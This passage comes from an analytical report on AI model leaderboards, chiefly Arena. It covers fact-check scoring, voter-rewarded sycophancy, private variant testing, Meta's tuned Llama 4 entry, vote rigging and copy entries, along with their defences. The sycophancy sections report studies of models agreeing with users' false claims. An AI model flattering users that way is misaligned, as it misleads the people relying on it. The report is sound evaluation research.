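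Arena does not report how often voters chose the less accurate answer. It reports a weak positive correlation between models' preference scores and their factuality scores, so a model's popularity is a poor guide to its factual accuracy. Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as the weight on factuality increased. OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models mostly rose or stayed level, while Claude and Gemini models fell or stayed level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply.

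According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards*, the factuality ranking is off by default, and readers have to turn it on from a menu of corrections on the text and search leaderboards. The standard table shows a ranking based on preference alone.

### Who checks the checker

Arena argues that models are increasingly better than people at checking facts. That may well be true, but Arena's description of its method doesn't include an error rate for the checker. The calibration in step 3 means that claims given an 80 per cent probability should be true about 80 per cent of the time. The checker could still be less accurate in some languages or subjects, or with some providers' writing styles.

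An average that looks right can also hide many mistakes. Suppose the checker wrongly rejects 5 per cent of true claims and accepts 30 per cent of false ones. A model whose claims are 87 per cent true would have a measured rate of 0.87 × 95% + 0.13 × 30% = 86.6 per cent, which is almost exactly right. But a model whose claims are 95 per cent true would measure 91.8 per cent, so the checker would shrink the real difference of 8 points between the models to about 5.

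Arena's fact-check can also be wrong, because it counts a claim as true if credible online sources support it. The hand fact-check described in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* found "zombie statistics", false figures that even reputable sources such as *Encyclopaedia Britannica* sometimes repeat. Arena's check could pass a model that repeats one of these figures and fail a model that gives the correct one.

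The check cannot catch false claims that no web page can disprove, such as Arena's example of a model that says "I ran all tests and they passed" when it ran none. The average also gives every claim equal weight, so a fatal mistake about a drug counts no more than a wrong publication date. Arena calls the checking "very pedantic" and notes that a very informative answer that is 90 per cent true may be more useful than a nearly empty one that is entirely true.

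As with the labeller for agent sessions, an organiser should test such a checker on random samples of each provider's claims and publish the error rates. Without those rates, readers can't tell whether a small difference in factuality between two providers comes from the checker's errors.

### Agreement and flattery

Voters may also reward an answer for agreeing with them. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with users *sycophancy*. It is hard to measure because agreement is correct when the user is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, which enters models on Arena, therefore judged the user's claim as well as the answer. A language model graded 12,759 Chatbot Arena battles in which the user had made a claim, placing each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. On 299 other examples,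 the grader matched the majority of three human judges 92 per cent of the time.

| Behaviour | Winner did it more | Loser did it more | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the user | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Agreed when it should have objected | 10.9% | 8.8% | +2.0 |
| Strongly objected to a valid claim | 2.2% | 6.3% | −4.1 |

When only one answer wrongly agreed with the user, it won about 55 per cent of the time, and when only one wrongly attacked a valid claim, it lost about 74 per cent of the time. Arena's voters therefore seem to penalise wrongful attacks more than they reward wrongful agreement, and much of their apparent preference for agreement is reasonable.

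The more agreeable answer had a larger advantage than average, 23.4 points, when the user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid. When a user made an invalid claim but seemed open to correction, the less agreeable answer had a slight advantage. Only 18 per cent of the battles with claims involved moral or interpersonal matters, while 86 per cent involved factual ones (a battle could involve both). A contest that attracted more people with personal problems could reward flattery much more than Arena did.

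*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) supports this concern with an experiment in which 500 people had brief personal conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they would most like to continue with. Of these people, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) also reports that people clearly preferred unconditional validation, despite its risks to their judgment.

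Amazon asked Alexa users about speaking to the socialbot again, and the 500 participants had to make a similar decision. If the participants had been asked which chatbot gave the better advice, one that flattered them less might have won.

Companies also train models on votes, so voters' preference for agreement could make future models more sycophantic, though votes are unlikely to be the main cause of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three openly documented models at each stage of training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 per cent of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The result may not hold for commercial models tuned heavily on user feedback.

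An organiser could control for agreement as for length, by adding a term to the regression, but this would also penalise models for confirming true claims. A fairer term would count only agreement with false or unsupported claims, which requires reliably judging the user's claims as well as the model's. A web search can't settle those judgments for moral and personal questions, where Arena's voters rewarded unjustified agreement most.

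## Private test versions and unequal access for competitors

Before releasing a model, a provider can enter several versions of it in a contest and publish only the one that scores best. These unreleased versions, which the organiser tests under code names, are called *private variants*. The provider sees their scores, but the public may not. Picking the best of many variants raises the published score partly through luck and partly by fitting the model to the contest's voters.

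### Choosing the best of several scores

Suppose a provider tests ten equally good variants. Sampling error makes some of their scores too high and others too low, and the provider publishes the highest. On average, this score is too high by

expected excess = c × standard error

where c is the average of the largest of N random numbers from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It is 0.56 for two numbers, 1.54 for ten and 2.00 for 27. The table uses a standard error of 10 points, which on Arena's scale takes about 1,200 votes per variant:

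| Equally good variants tested | Average excess in the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 5 | 12 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

The excess grows slowly with the number of variants, but the top models on a leaderboard have similar scores. In mid-November 2026, an extra 20 points would have moved the eighth model on Arena's text leaderboard to third. The confidence interval does not account for this excess, because the usual formula does not correct for choosing among variants.

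New votes on the chosen variant correct this error, because a variant that was lucky in the test has no reason to be lucky again. If the organiser discards the test votes and counts only new ones, the average excess is zero from the start. If the organiser keeps the test votes, it shrinks gradually:

remaining excess = original excess × test votes / (test votes + new votes)

An excess of 20 points from 1,200 test votes falls to 7.5 points after 2,000 new votes and to 2 points after 10,800.

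In practice, variants also differ in quality. Suppose the true scores of ten variants have a standard deviation of 10 points, the same as the standard error. Their measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points, and the highest-scoring one measures about 22 points above the average variant. Half of that lead is luck and disappears with new votes. The other 11 points remain because voters prefer this variant. A rival can't expect this gain if it has equally good candidates but picks one without testing them on the contest's voters.

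Those 11 points reflect a better product for customers if the variant won by following instructions more carefully, but if it won by writing longer or more flattering answers, the provider has mostly learned what the contest's voters reward.

### What *The Leaderboard Illusion* found

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined how Arena treated its competitors between January 2024 and April 2025. The data covered 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 providers. Most of the battles came from logs Arena had published. The researchers also collected 5,800 battles from the website and used about 197,000 conversations Arena had sent to models from Cohere, an AI company.

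Cohere employs the lead authors and enters its own models on Arena, so it has an interest in the findings, although outsiders can check many of the figures against public data. The investigation began when one of Cohere's models, Aya Expanse, seemed to be getting fewer battles than its commercial rivals. The researchers asked the organisers about this in November 2024 and learned that some providers were testing several variants privately.

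To find out who owned the anonymous models, the researchers asked each one which company had made it, and counted only models that answered consistently. This method can fail because a model may name the wrong company. From January to March 2025 they found 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google. Another 16 on Arena's vision leaderboard, where models answer questions about pictures, brought Meta's total to 43. Reka, a small startup, had one, and no academic laboratory had any. The 27 Meta variants appeared in March, just before the company released its Llama 4 models, so the count may exaggerate Meta's lead over providers that launched models at other times.

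The researchers couldn't see the private variants' scores, so they estimated the benefit of testing in two other ways. The first was a simulation of variants with an average score of 1,200. Their paper gives inconsistent figures for the gain. The main text gives about 50 points from testing 20 variants, while a summary of findings gives about 100 points from only ten. By the formula above, the variants' scores would need a standard deviation of 27 points to produce the first gain and 65 to produce the second. Both are far above the sampling error of a score based on 1,200 votes, so gains this large would require far fewer votes or real differences between the variants.

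The second was an experiment on Arena itself. In March 2025 the researchers entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the organisers that they were the same. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers also entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better than the other on some internal tests. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

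### Llama 4 Maverick

Even a score that involves no luck can mislead if the model tested is not the one people can use. In April 2025, Meta released a version of Llama 4 Maverick for download that differed from the one it had entered on Arena, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental.

Arena's organisers wrote, in a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They added that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". They published more than 2,000 of the model's battles for inspection, promised to add the downloadable version to the leaderboard and changed their rules.

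More votes could not have solved this problem, since they would only have made the experimental version's score more precise. The scores of Meta's 27 private variants are not public, so it is unclear whether Meta used those tests to choose this version.

### Unequal numbers of battles

Besides private testing, Singh and colleagues examined how often Arena used each provider's models. For each provider, they measured the largest share of a day's battles that any single model took part in. This reached 34 per cent for Google and OpenAI, 22 per cent for xAI and 17.9 per cent for Meta, but only 3.3 per cent for Reka. These peaks show how strongly Arena could favour a model on one day, not how it treated each provider on average.

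Total shares of the battle data are a better guide to the average. The researchers estimated them from the number of battles each group of models had played:

| Models | Estimated share of the data |
|---|---|
| All proprietary models | 61.4% |
| of which OpenAI | 20.4% |
| of which Google | 19.2% |
| 83 open-weight models | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open-source models | 8.9% |

The difference per model is smaller than the difference between these totals. If the other 119 of the 243 models were all proprietary, each had about 0.52 per cent of the data on average, compared with 0.36 per cent for an open-weight model and 0.22 per cent for a fully open-source one. But a provider can learn from the conversations of all its models, so the totals matter more for training.

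Arena had also almost stopped using 205 of the 243 older models in battles, according to Singh and colleagues, although its published code listed only 47 as retired. The removals affected 80 per cent of proprietary models, 87.8 per cent of open-weight models and 89 per cent of fully open-source models. The gap is modest, since keeping about ten more of the 124 open models would have made the rates equal. The lack of notice is more serious, because a provider couldn't tell that its model had stopped collecting votes.

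Removing models can also distort the remaining scores if visitors' requests change over time. The researchers simulated four models on two kinds of task. Model B beat model D in 90 per cent of battles on the first kind but only 20 per cent on the second. The first 1,000 battles were mostly on the first kind of task, and the next 1,000 shifted towards the second. When the researchers removed D halfway through, B kept its early wins over D and never faced D on the tasks where D was stronger. B and C then ranked higher, and A and D lower, than when all four models stayed until the end.

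Another simulation used seven models with known strengths. When the researchers allowed only certain pairs to meet, 2,000 battles were not enough to rank the four weakest models correctly. The Bradley–Terry model can compare two groups of models only if some battles connect them and each group has won at least one of those battles. Singh and colleagues show that removing models could break these connections, but not that this had happened on Arena. Arena still counts old battles against retired models when it calculates scores, which helps keep the groups connected, but those battles reflect what visitors asked at the time.

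### Training on contest data

Battles are also a source of training data. A provider that runs its own model receives every prompt Arena sends to that model. If another company hosts the model, the provider may have to rely on published data or ask Arena for 20 per cent of the conversations involving its model. Entering more variants brings in more prompts. Cohere raised the share of prompts it collected from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent by moving from one variant to three.

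Visitors repeat some prompts from month to month, so one month's prompts are useful for preparing a model for the next month's battles. Among the single-turn conversations that Cohere received, 7.3 per cent of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. Including prompts with nearly the same meaning raised the figure to 9 per cent.

To measure what the data are worth, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). Each version had the same amount of training, but they differed in how much of the material came from Arena battles. The researchers then tested them on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena visitors. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The versions also took MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

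| Share of training material from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112 per cent in relative terms, while the score on MMLU, a knowledge test, fell slightly. The researchers conclude that the benefit was specific to Arena. MMLU is a weak test of that conclusion, because a model can become much better at answering open questions without learning more facts. Testing the model on conversations from another source would have been better, because if the gain had disappeared there, it would clearly have been specific to Arena. Without that test, some of the gain could be a general improvement in conversation.

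### Arena's reply

In a detailed published reply to the study, Arena welcomed some of the recommendations but disputed several claims, some of which are better supported than others.

**Identical copies.** The experiment with two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B was meant to show that a provider could publish the higher of two scores that differ only by chance. Arena correctly pointed out that the copies' confidence intervals overlap, so the experiment gives no reason to think that their strengths differ. The interval for the 17-point gap between them runs from about −14 to 46 points. However, overlapping intervals don't prevent a provider from publishing the higher score. With two copies and errors of this size, that score overstates the model's strength by about 6 points on average. The 38-point gap between the two versions of Aya-Vision-32B is harder to explain by chance, since its interval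 runs from about 7 to 75 points.

Arena objected that the simulated gain of 100 points depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants' scores varied. Its own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes arrive. Arena's figure is much more plausible for luck alone, since the formula for the best of several scores gives about 14 points for the same case. Arena also argued that any larger gain must come from "substantial model improvements", and that helping providers find their best model is a good thing. The second claim is true only if the preferences of Arena's voters are a good guide to what other users need, which can't be tested with new votes from the same public.

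According to Arena, any provider could test as many variants as the system had room for, and large laboratories tested more because they developed more. Arena also said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as for companies such as xAI and OpenAI. This is good evidence against a fixed list of favoured companies, but the comparison leaves out Meta, for which the researchers counted 43 variants. A right to test also does little for a provider that doesn't know about it, and Cohere began private testing only after learning that others were doing it.

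Arena said that it had published its rules for unreleased models in March 2024. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, an earlier version of those rules, allows providers to test unreleased models anonymously, so that practice was public. The researchers have a better case than Arena on testing many variants at once. Arena promised in its reply that a future version would "explicitly state" that all providers may do this, which suggests that the existing version was not explicit.

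Arena said the researchers had put open models' share of battles at 8.8 per cent, when the true figure was 40.9 per cent. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models, while Arena's also includes open-weight models such as Llama. The researchers' two open categories add up to 38.6 per cent, close to Arena's figure. Proprietary models have about 60 per cent of battles in both sets of numbers.

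**Training on Arena data.** Arena rejected the 112 per cent gain as evidence about its leaderboard, because Arena-Hard uses fixed prompts and an AI judge instead of human voters. The objection is fair, but Singh and colleagues note that Arena-Hard's rankings have had a 98.6 per cent correlation with those of Arena's voters. That correlation might be lower, though, for a model trained on prompts like the ones in the test. The experiment makes it likely that training on Arena data would raise a model's Arena score, but it doesn't show by how much.

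Both sides agree that some models got more battles than others. Arena confirmed that it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. A new visitor who kept getting weak answers might well leave. But the policy gives leading providers more conversations to learn from, which can help them stay ahead.

### The rules since April 2026

Arena has since made its rules clearer. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* contains the version of 30 April 2026. These are its main rules on testing:

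- A model needs at least 1,000 votes, and usually more, before it has a stable score.
- All providers may test several variants of an unreleased model, as far as Arena's systems allow.
- Arena gives each variant its own code name and tells only the provider how it scored. The provider can withdraw a variant before the test is complete.
- If the provider later releases a variant, Arena marks its score as preliminary until it has collected enough votes since the release.
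- Once Arena starts testing a public model, it will not stop the test, and it publishes the score at the end.

The last rule stops a provider from hiding a bad score for a model that people can already use, but it doesn't apply to private variants. With the minimum of 1,000 votes each, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants would look about 22 points better than it is.

Arena's preliminary label partly addresses this problem. In 2025 Arena first planned to label only models whose providers had tested more than ten variants in parallel, and to remove the label after 2,000 new votes. The label it introduced that September covers every model tested anonymously before release. But Arena's rules don't set a number of votes after which the label is removed, or require Arena to discard the votes from the test. Readers therefore can't calculate how much of the original luck remains in the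 score.

New rules also address what went wrong with Llama 4 Maverick. A model can appear on the leaderboard before its general release if visitors can already use it on Arena. The provider must publicly promise to release it within two weeks of the score and confirm in writing that the released model will be identical. If the released model differs, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test the public version. The provider must also keep the model available for at least 30 days. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a newer version of Arena's rules that also covers agents, requires models to be available worldwide.

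Singh and colleagues had asked for five changes. Arena had fully made one of them by April 2026:

| What the researchers asked for | Arena's rules in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every variant's score, with no withdrawals | Providers may withdraw unreleased variants, whose scores stay private |
| Set a public limit on variants, such as three at a time | No fixed limit |
| Retire the same proportion of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No such requirement |
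| Choose pairs mainly to reduce uncertainty in the scores | Public models usually have equal chances, but new and leading ones may appear more often |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Every battle must include at least one public model, and at least 20 per cent of battles must be between two public models, so private variants could take part in up to 80 per cent. Arena also gives providers the conversations from these tests, with personal information removed, to help them improve their models.

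Some private testing is worth allowing because it gives providers early feedback and keeps voters from knowing which company they are judging. An organiser can keep these benefits and still protect the ranking by calculating public scores only from votes cast after release. Publishing the number of variants each provider tested would also let readers estimate how much luck to expect in an early score. Any limit on private variants should apply to each provider as a whole, since a provider could otherwise avoid it by describing its variants as different models.

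Providers care about a model's rank at launch because they use it in advertising. On 10 August 2026, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) announced a new image model by its rank and reported a gain of 79 points over the previous version. Arena added a preview of the model to its leaderboard the same day, so at least some of the votes must have come before the announcement. Choosing the luckiest of several variants is unlikely to explain a gain of 79 points, but it could easily decide whether a model launches in second or third place.

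### Arena's commercial interests

Some of the companies Arena ranks also pay it for AI Evaluations, a service that uses visitors' feedback to analyse how models perform. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion in October 2026, up from $1.7 billion in January. When it announced the investment, Arena said that the world needed a neutral third party to test AI models and that it was taking on this role.

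Sacra, a firm that researches private companies for investors, infers from Arena's rapid growth that its early revenue came mainly from a few leading AI laboratories and large businesses. Arena charges customers according to how much they test, so a strict limit on private variants could reduce its revenue if those tests are part of the paid service.

None of this is evidence that Arena changes scores for paying customers. Arena publishes its ranking code and samples of votes, which makes some kinds of favouritism easier to detect. But outsiders can't use them to find out how many variants a customer tested or which scores the customer withdrew. Arena could reduce this conflict of interest by publishing that information and naming the providers that pay it.

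Arena has also begun to build products from its visitors' votes. In February 2026 it introduced Max, a program built with more than 5 million votes that sends each request to the model most likely to answer it well. In October it released a new version for agents and advertised its performance on Agent Arena. Arena runs that ranking, so it was judging its own product alongside its customers' models.

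Arena itself has provided the clearest evidence that training on contest data can raise a contest score. On 2 October 2026 it reported that it had trained image models on 5 million of its visitors' votes, together with scores from written criteria. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives the results of blind battles on Arena's live leaderboard. The open-weight model FLUX.2-dev started at 1,132.8 points, rose to 1,190.3 after the first stage of training, and reached 1,202.1 after the third. By the usual formula, the final version should beat the original in about 60 per cent of battles. Both versions ran with the same settings, so the training probably caused the gain.

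Arena announced that FLUX.2-dev had reached second place on the leaderboard, but this can only mean second among open models. On the full image leaderboard of 3 June, the top two scores were 1,384 and 1,280 (Arena, 2026). FLUX.2-dev's score of 1,202 would have placed it tenth, just behind an open-weight Ideogram model with 1,204. Arena's training also raised a different Ideogram 4 model to 1,223.5, above every open model on the public list.

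This result answers part of Arena's objection to *The Leaderboard Illusion*. The 2025 experiment used an AI judge, whereas here human voters preferred images from a model trained on earlier votes. The result doesn't confirm the 112 per cent figure, which concerned a different kind of model and a different measure. It also doesn't show that the gain was superficial, because image models are largely meant to please people.

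A provider can also gain points without training on votes. In November 2026, Arena reported a 50-point rise for a model trained to build applications. AI agents had tried out and judged each application, and the model learned from their judgments. To find out whether either kind of training made a model more useful in general, a buyer would have to test the old and new versions on work that neither the model nor Arena's voters had influenced.

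## Dishonest votes and duplicate entries

Anyone can vote on an open leaderboard, including people who care more about which model wins than about which answer is better. Employees or fans of a provider may want its model to rise, and gamblers may have money on the result. Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* describes a bet on Polymarket that depends on which company leads Arena's text leaderboard at noon, New York time, on 31 December 2026. Castle sells bot-detection software, so it has an interest in warning about bots, but the bet gives outsiders a reason to cast false votes. A provider can also try to move up the leaderboard by entering copies of a model, which requires no false votes.

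### How a copy can change the order

A model's place on the leaderboard depends on how it and its rivals do against everyone else. The same is true of the *Borda count*, an old election method in which each voter ranks all the candidates and a candidate gets a point for every candidate ranked below it. For pairwise votes, *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) defines the Borda count as the sum of a candidate's chances of beating each of the others. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the votes of people with different preferences produces the Borda order.

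If every pair of models meets equally often, ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by average win rate. A model with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every opponent, so it has more predicted wins in total, and the fit makes each model's predicted wins equal its actual wins. If some pairs meet more often than others, the two rankings can differ.

Suppose four models meet equally often, with these win rates:

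| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Average | Average after a copy of C joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 48% | 70% | 50% | 56.0% | 59.5% |
| B | 52% | – | 55% | 70% | 59.0% | 58.0% |
| C | 30% | 45% | – | 55% | 43.3% | 45.0% |
| D | 50% | 30% | 45% | – | 41.7% | 42.5% |

B ranks first, about 16 points ahead of A on Arena's scale. Then somebody enters a near-copy of C, which gets the same results as C and wins half its battles against C. A beats C easily but B doesn't, so the new entry moves A into first place, about 9 points ahead of B, even though B still wins 52 per cent of its battles against A.

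More votes would not reverse this change, which happens because one strength score per model can't account for these win rates. If it could, adding a copy would change the order only by chance.

False votes can help a model in the same indirect way. A vote for C over B lowers B's average, which helps A even though A was not in the battle.

### How large the effects are in simulations

Fleisig and colleagues tested these weaknesses on about 100,000 public Arena votes covering 55 models. They also tested *selective prompting*, which means asking many questions of a kind that suits one model and then voting honestly. These were the largest gains for any model:

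| What the researchers added | Largest gain |
|---|---|
| Up to 10,000 insincere votes | 20 places |
| Up to 10,000 battles on favourable prompts | 15 places |
| Up to 10 copies of another model | 15 places |
| Copies and favourable prompts together | 45 places |

The last figure is unusual, since only nine models gained more than ten places from the combination. Copies alone usually raised a model by one to seven places. About 2,000 insincere votes, less than 2 per cent of the total, were enough to raise a model by two or three places. Models just below a cluster of close rivals were the easiest to move, because a few extra points took them past several others.

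These are simulations on released data, so they aren't evidence of fraud on Arena. They also leave out a live site's defences, and the main results for insincere votes assume that the attacker knows which models are in each battle. In practice, an attacker could identify the models only some of the time, because their recognisable writing habits don't appear in every response.

The number of votes needed to move a leaderboard grows roughly in proportion to its total votes. Arena's text leaderboard had 9.2 million votes in November 2026, so 2 per cent would be 184,000. A specialised leaderboard with 100,000 votes would be much easier to move.

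Two earlier simulations used 1.7 million old votes. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found that a few hundred false votes could raise a model's rank. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) found that moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes.

### Making false votes expensive

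No organiser can stop someone who hires enough people to vote, but an organiser can make this expensive. Huang, Nasr and colleagues, who worked with Arena's developers, estimate an attacker's costs as

total cost = accounts needed × price per account + requests × price per request + preparation

A request is any question sent to the site, whether or not a vote follows. In the researchers' simulation, the 3,127 votes required about 206,000 requests, because the model the attacker wanted to promote appeared in few battles. On a site with no defences, one account could send all of these requests, and the researchers estimated the total cost at about $440, nearly all of it for preparation.

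If the site limits each account to 100 requests, the attacker needs 2,060 accounts. At $1 per account, that adds only $2,060 to the cost of the attack, so a limit does little unless accounts are hard to get. Requiring a phone number or an established account elsewhere would make accounts more expensive for an attacker, and most honest visitors already have one.

Requiring a login also has drawbacks for the contest, because people may ask different questions when they are no longer anonymous, and some will leave. One compromise is to let everyone vote but also calculate a separate ranking from verified accounts alone. If a model does much better in the open ranking, the organiser should find out why before publishing it.

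A limit on requests per account also affects honest visitors. Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest basing it on normal use, for instance the median number of requests, which would restrict about half of honest accounts. A higher limit restricts fewer of them but gives each false account more influence. Limits also help when nobody is cheating, because they reduce the influence of the most active voters.

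The organiser can also make each request more expensive for an attacker. A CAPTCHA, a puzzle designed to stop automated programs, adds a small cost for the attacker but slightly annoys everyone else. Giving less weight to repeated prompts would cost an attacker about $2.20 per request, or about $450,000 for 206,000 requests, according to Huang, Nasr and colleagues. But honest visitors also repeat prompts, and the measure may not stop a provider from promoting its own model, which it can recognise more easily than an outsider can.

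These calculations assume that the attacker waits for one particular model to appear. Min and colleagues showed that also voting on other models is far more efficient, so limits on requests protect less than one would expect from the figure of 206,000.

### Looking for suspicious voters

An organiser can also compare each person's votes with those of other visitors. Huang, Nasr and colleagues propose a test that starts by using past votes to estimate how often honest people choose each model. It then calculates how unlikely a voter's record is:

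T = −2 × ln(chance of first vote × chance of second vote × …)

A higher T means a less likely record. The organiser simulates many honest voters and flags a real voter if fewer than 1 per cent of the simulated voters have a T at least as high.

Suppose honest visitors choose a weak model in 40 per cent of its battles. The probability that an honest visitor would choose it six times out of six is 0.4^6, or about 0.4 per cent, so the test flags anyone who does. The test needs several votes from the same person, which is another reason to want a login. It misses someone who always votes for a model that usually wins, since each of those votes looks normal, so the organiser should also check whether a voter chooses one model much more often than other people do.

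False alarms are the test's main drawback. If a contest has a million honest voters, the test flags about 10,000 of them. If there are also 1,000 dishonest voters and the test catches 900, only 8 per cent of the flagged voters are dishonest. Discarding the votes of all 10,900 would hardly affect the precision of a large leaderboard, but it could bias the result, because the honest people among them have unusual tastes. Since preferences differ by age, a test based on mostly young voters might flag an older person's honest votes.

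The test also failed in simulations against attackers who used the public ranking to make the rest of their votes look normal. Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest publishing slightly altered scores, so that anyone whose votes imitate the published scores stands out. Larger alterations make cheats easier to catch but the leaderboard less accurate. The top models' scores are so close that even small alterations would often reorder them. For a contest whose purpose is to publish a ranking, that loss of accuracy probably outweighs the benefit.

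Individual records won't reveal a group whose members each cast a few false votes. Castle recommends looking for accounts with similar email addresses, shared networks or activity at the same times. These checks require collecting more personal data and can also flag honest groups, such as a school class using compar:IA, whose members would share a network and vote during the same hour.

Dishonest votes also have to be detected before people act on the rankings. Castle writes that Spotify removed more than 500,000 artificial streams of a song in June 2026 and moved it from first to fourth on its US chart. By then, the betting site Kalshi had already settled a bet on the song reaching number one. There is no evidence that the musician was involved, or public proof that the streams were connected to the bet. A leaderboard could hold new votes for a few days to check them, although new models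 would then take longer to get a score.

### Dealing with copies

A provider can also improve its chance of ranking first by entering copies of its own model. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares each copy to an extra lottery ticket. If ten equally good models compete, each has a 10 per cent chance of coming first. If one provider enters five copies of its model, it holds five of the 14 entries and its chance rises to about 36 per cent. Unlike a provider that tests variants privately and releases the best, this provider leaves every copy on the public leaderboard.

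To estimate the effect on Arena, the researchers treated its scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths and simulated new votes. Some models gained seven places or more from one extra copy. The gains were larger on leaderboards with 30 or fewer votes per pair. Unlike the advantage in the four-model example, this one comes from chance and disappears as votes accumulate, because all the simulated votes were honest and fitted the Bradley–Terry model.

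An organiser can limit similar entries, but similarity is hard to judge because companies don't usually let a contest inspect their models, and a provider can change a copy slightly. A strict limit would also exclude models that customers want to compare. Five of the top eight models on Arena's text leaderboard in mid-November were Claude models, and a buyer may well want to know how they differ.

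Hays and colleagues propose a method called You-Rank-We-Rank, which doesn't require anyone to identify copies. Each provider ranks its own models in advance, and the organiser then corrects their scores:

corrected score = lowest score among the model itself and all models its provider ranked above it

Suppose a provider enters two copies, X1 and X2, and ranks X1 above X2. If X1 scores 1,490 and X2 scores 1,510, the organiser lowers X2's score to 1,490. If the scores are the other way round, the organiser changes neither. In both cases the provider's best score is X1's, so the second copy brings almost no advantage.

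A provider that misjudges its own models could withhold a good one, so Hays and colleagues suggest a version that corrects scores only when the models' confidence intervals overlap. The method also doesn't solve the problem in the four-model example, because a copy of C changes the scores of A and B before any correction.

Fleisig and colleagues address that problem by giving more weight to wins by strong models. They rank the models by their results in direct comparisons and calculate a weight for each model's wins:

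weight = (1 − β) + β / rank

When β is 0, all wins count equally, as they do now. When β is 0.75, a win by the top model has a weight of 1 and a win by the tenth-ranked model has a weight of 0.325. In the simulation, this setting reduced the largest gain that copies produced from 15 places to 8, but the average model's best gain rose from 2.74 places to 2.81. Even with no copies added, it also reversed the order of about 40 of the 1,485 pairs of models in the original ranking.

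The idea comes from elections. Kiribati uses the ordinary Borda count for some elections, while Nauru uses a version that gives 1/rank points. Research cited by Fleisig and colleagues found tactical voting and extra candidates in both countries, but both tactics seemed far less effective in Nauru. However, the benefit for AI rankings is still small, and an organiser should test the method on its own votes before adopting it.

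### Limiting the effect of selective prompts

Selective prompting is harder to call cheating, because each vote is honest. In one simulation, extra battles in Hungarian moved Reka Core from 33rd place to 18th. An influx of real Hungarian users could have the same effect.

Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping the prompts and giving each group equal weight. If the prompts were grouped into 40 languages, each language would determine 2.5 per cent of the ranking, even if it had only 20 battles. A few votes in a language with few battles would then have a large effect, which could make manipulation easier.

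Reweighting the votes to fixed shares based on real use is safer, because an influx of Hungarian votes then can't increase the language's influence. This doesn't protect against an influx within a category that the organiser hasn't defined. When the researchers grouped prompts by features such as creativity and mathematics instead of by language, selective prompting still raised models by up to 14 places.

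### What Arena does now

By January 2025, Arena had bot protection, limits on use and checks for malicious users, according to Huang, Nasr and colleagues. It also discarded votes when an answer mentioned a model's name, and was adding a CAPTCHA and a login. Arena said at the time that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard.

It is less clear which of these defences Arena uses today. Its rules of 30 April 2026 contain nothing about logins, vote limits or voter checks, and Arena invites visitors in its FAQ to submit as many prompts and votes as they like. Arena may have good reasons to keep the details secret, but it could publish the number of votes it discards without helping attackers much. The rules set no limit on near-identical models. Arena may retire a model when a newer one in the same series is available, which can reduce duplication, but it doesn't have to.

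Outsiders need access to the votes to look for fraud. In its earlier policy, LMArena promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025. In its April 2026 rules, it promises only a fraction of the data it collects. Full data would also help an attacker calculate which votes matter most, so publishing it after a few months would be a reasonable compromise. This would let researchers check past rankings while limiting attackers to old votes.

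## Checking a ranking against other evidence

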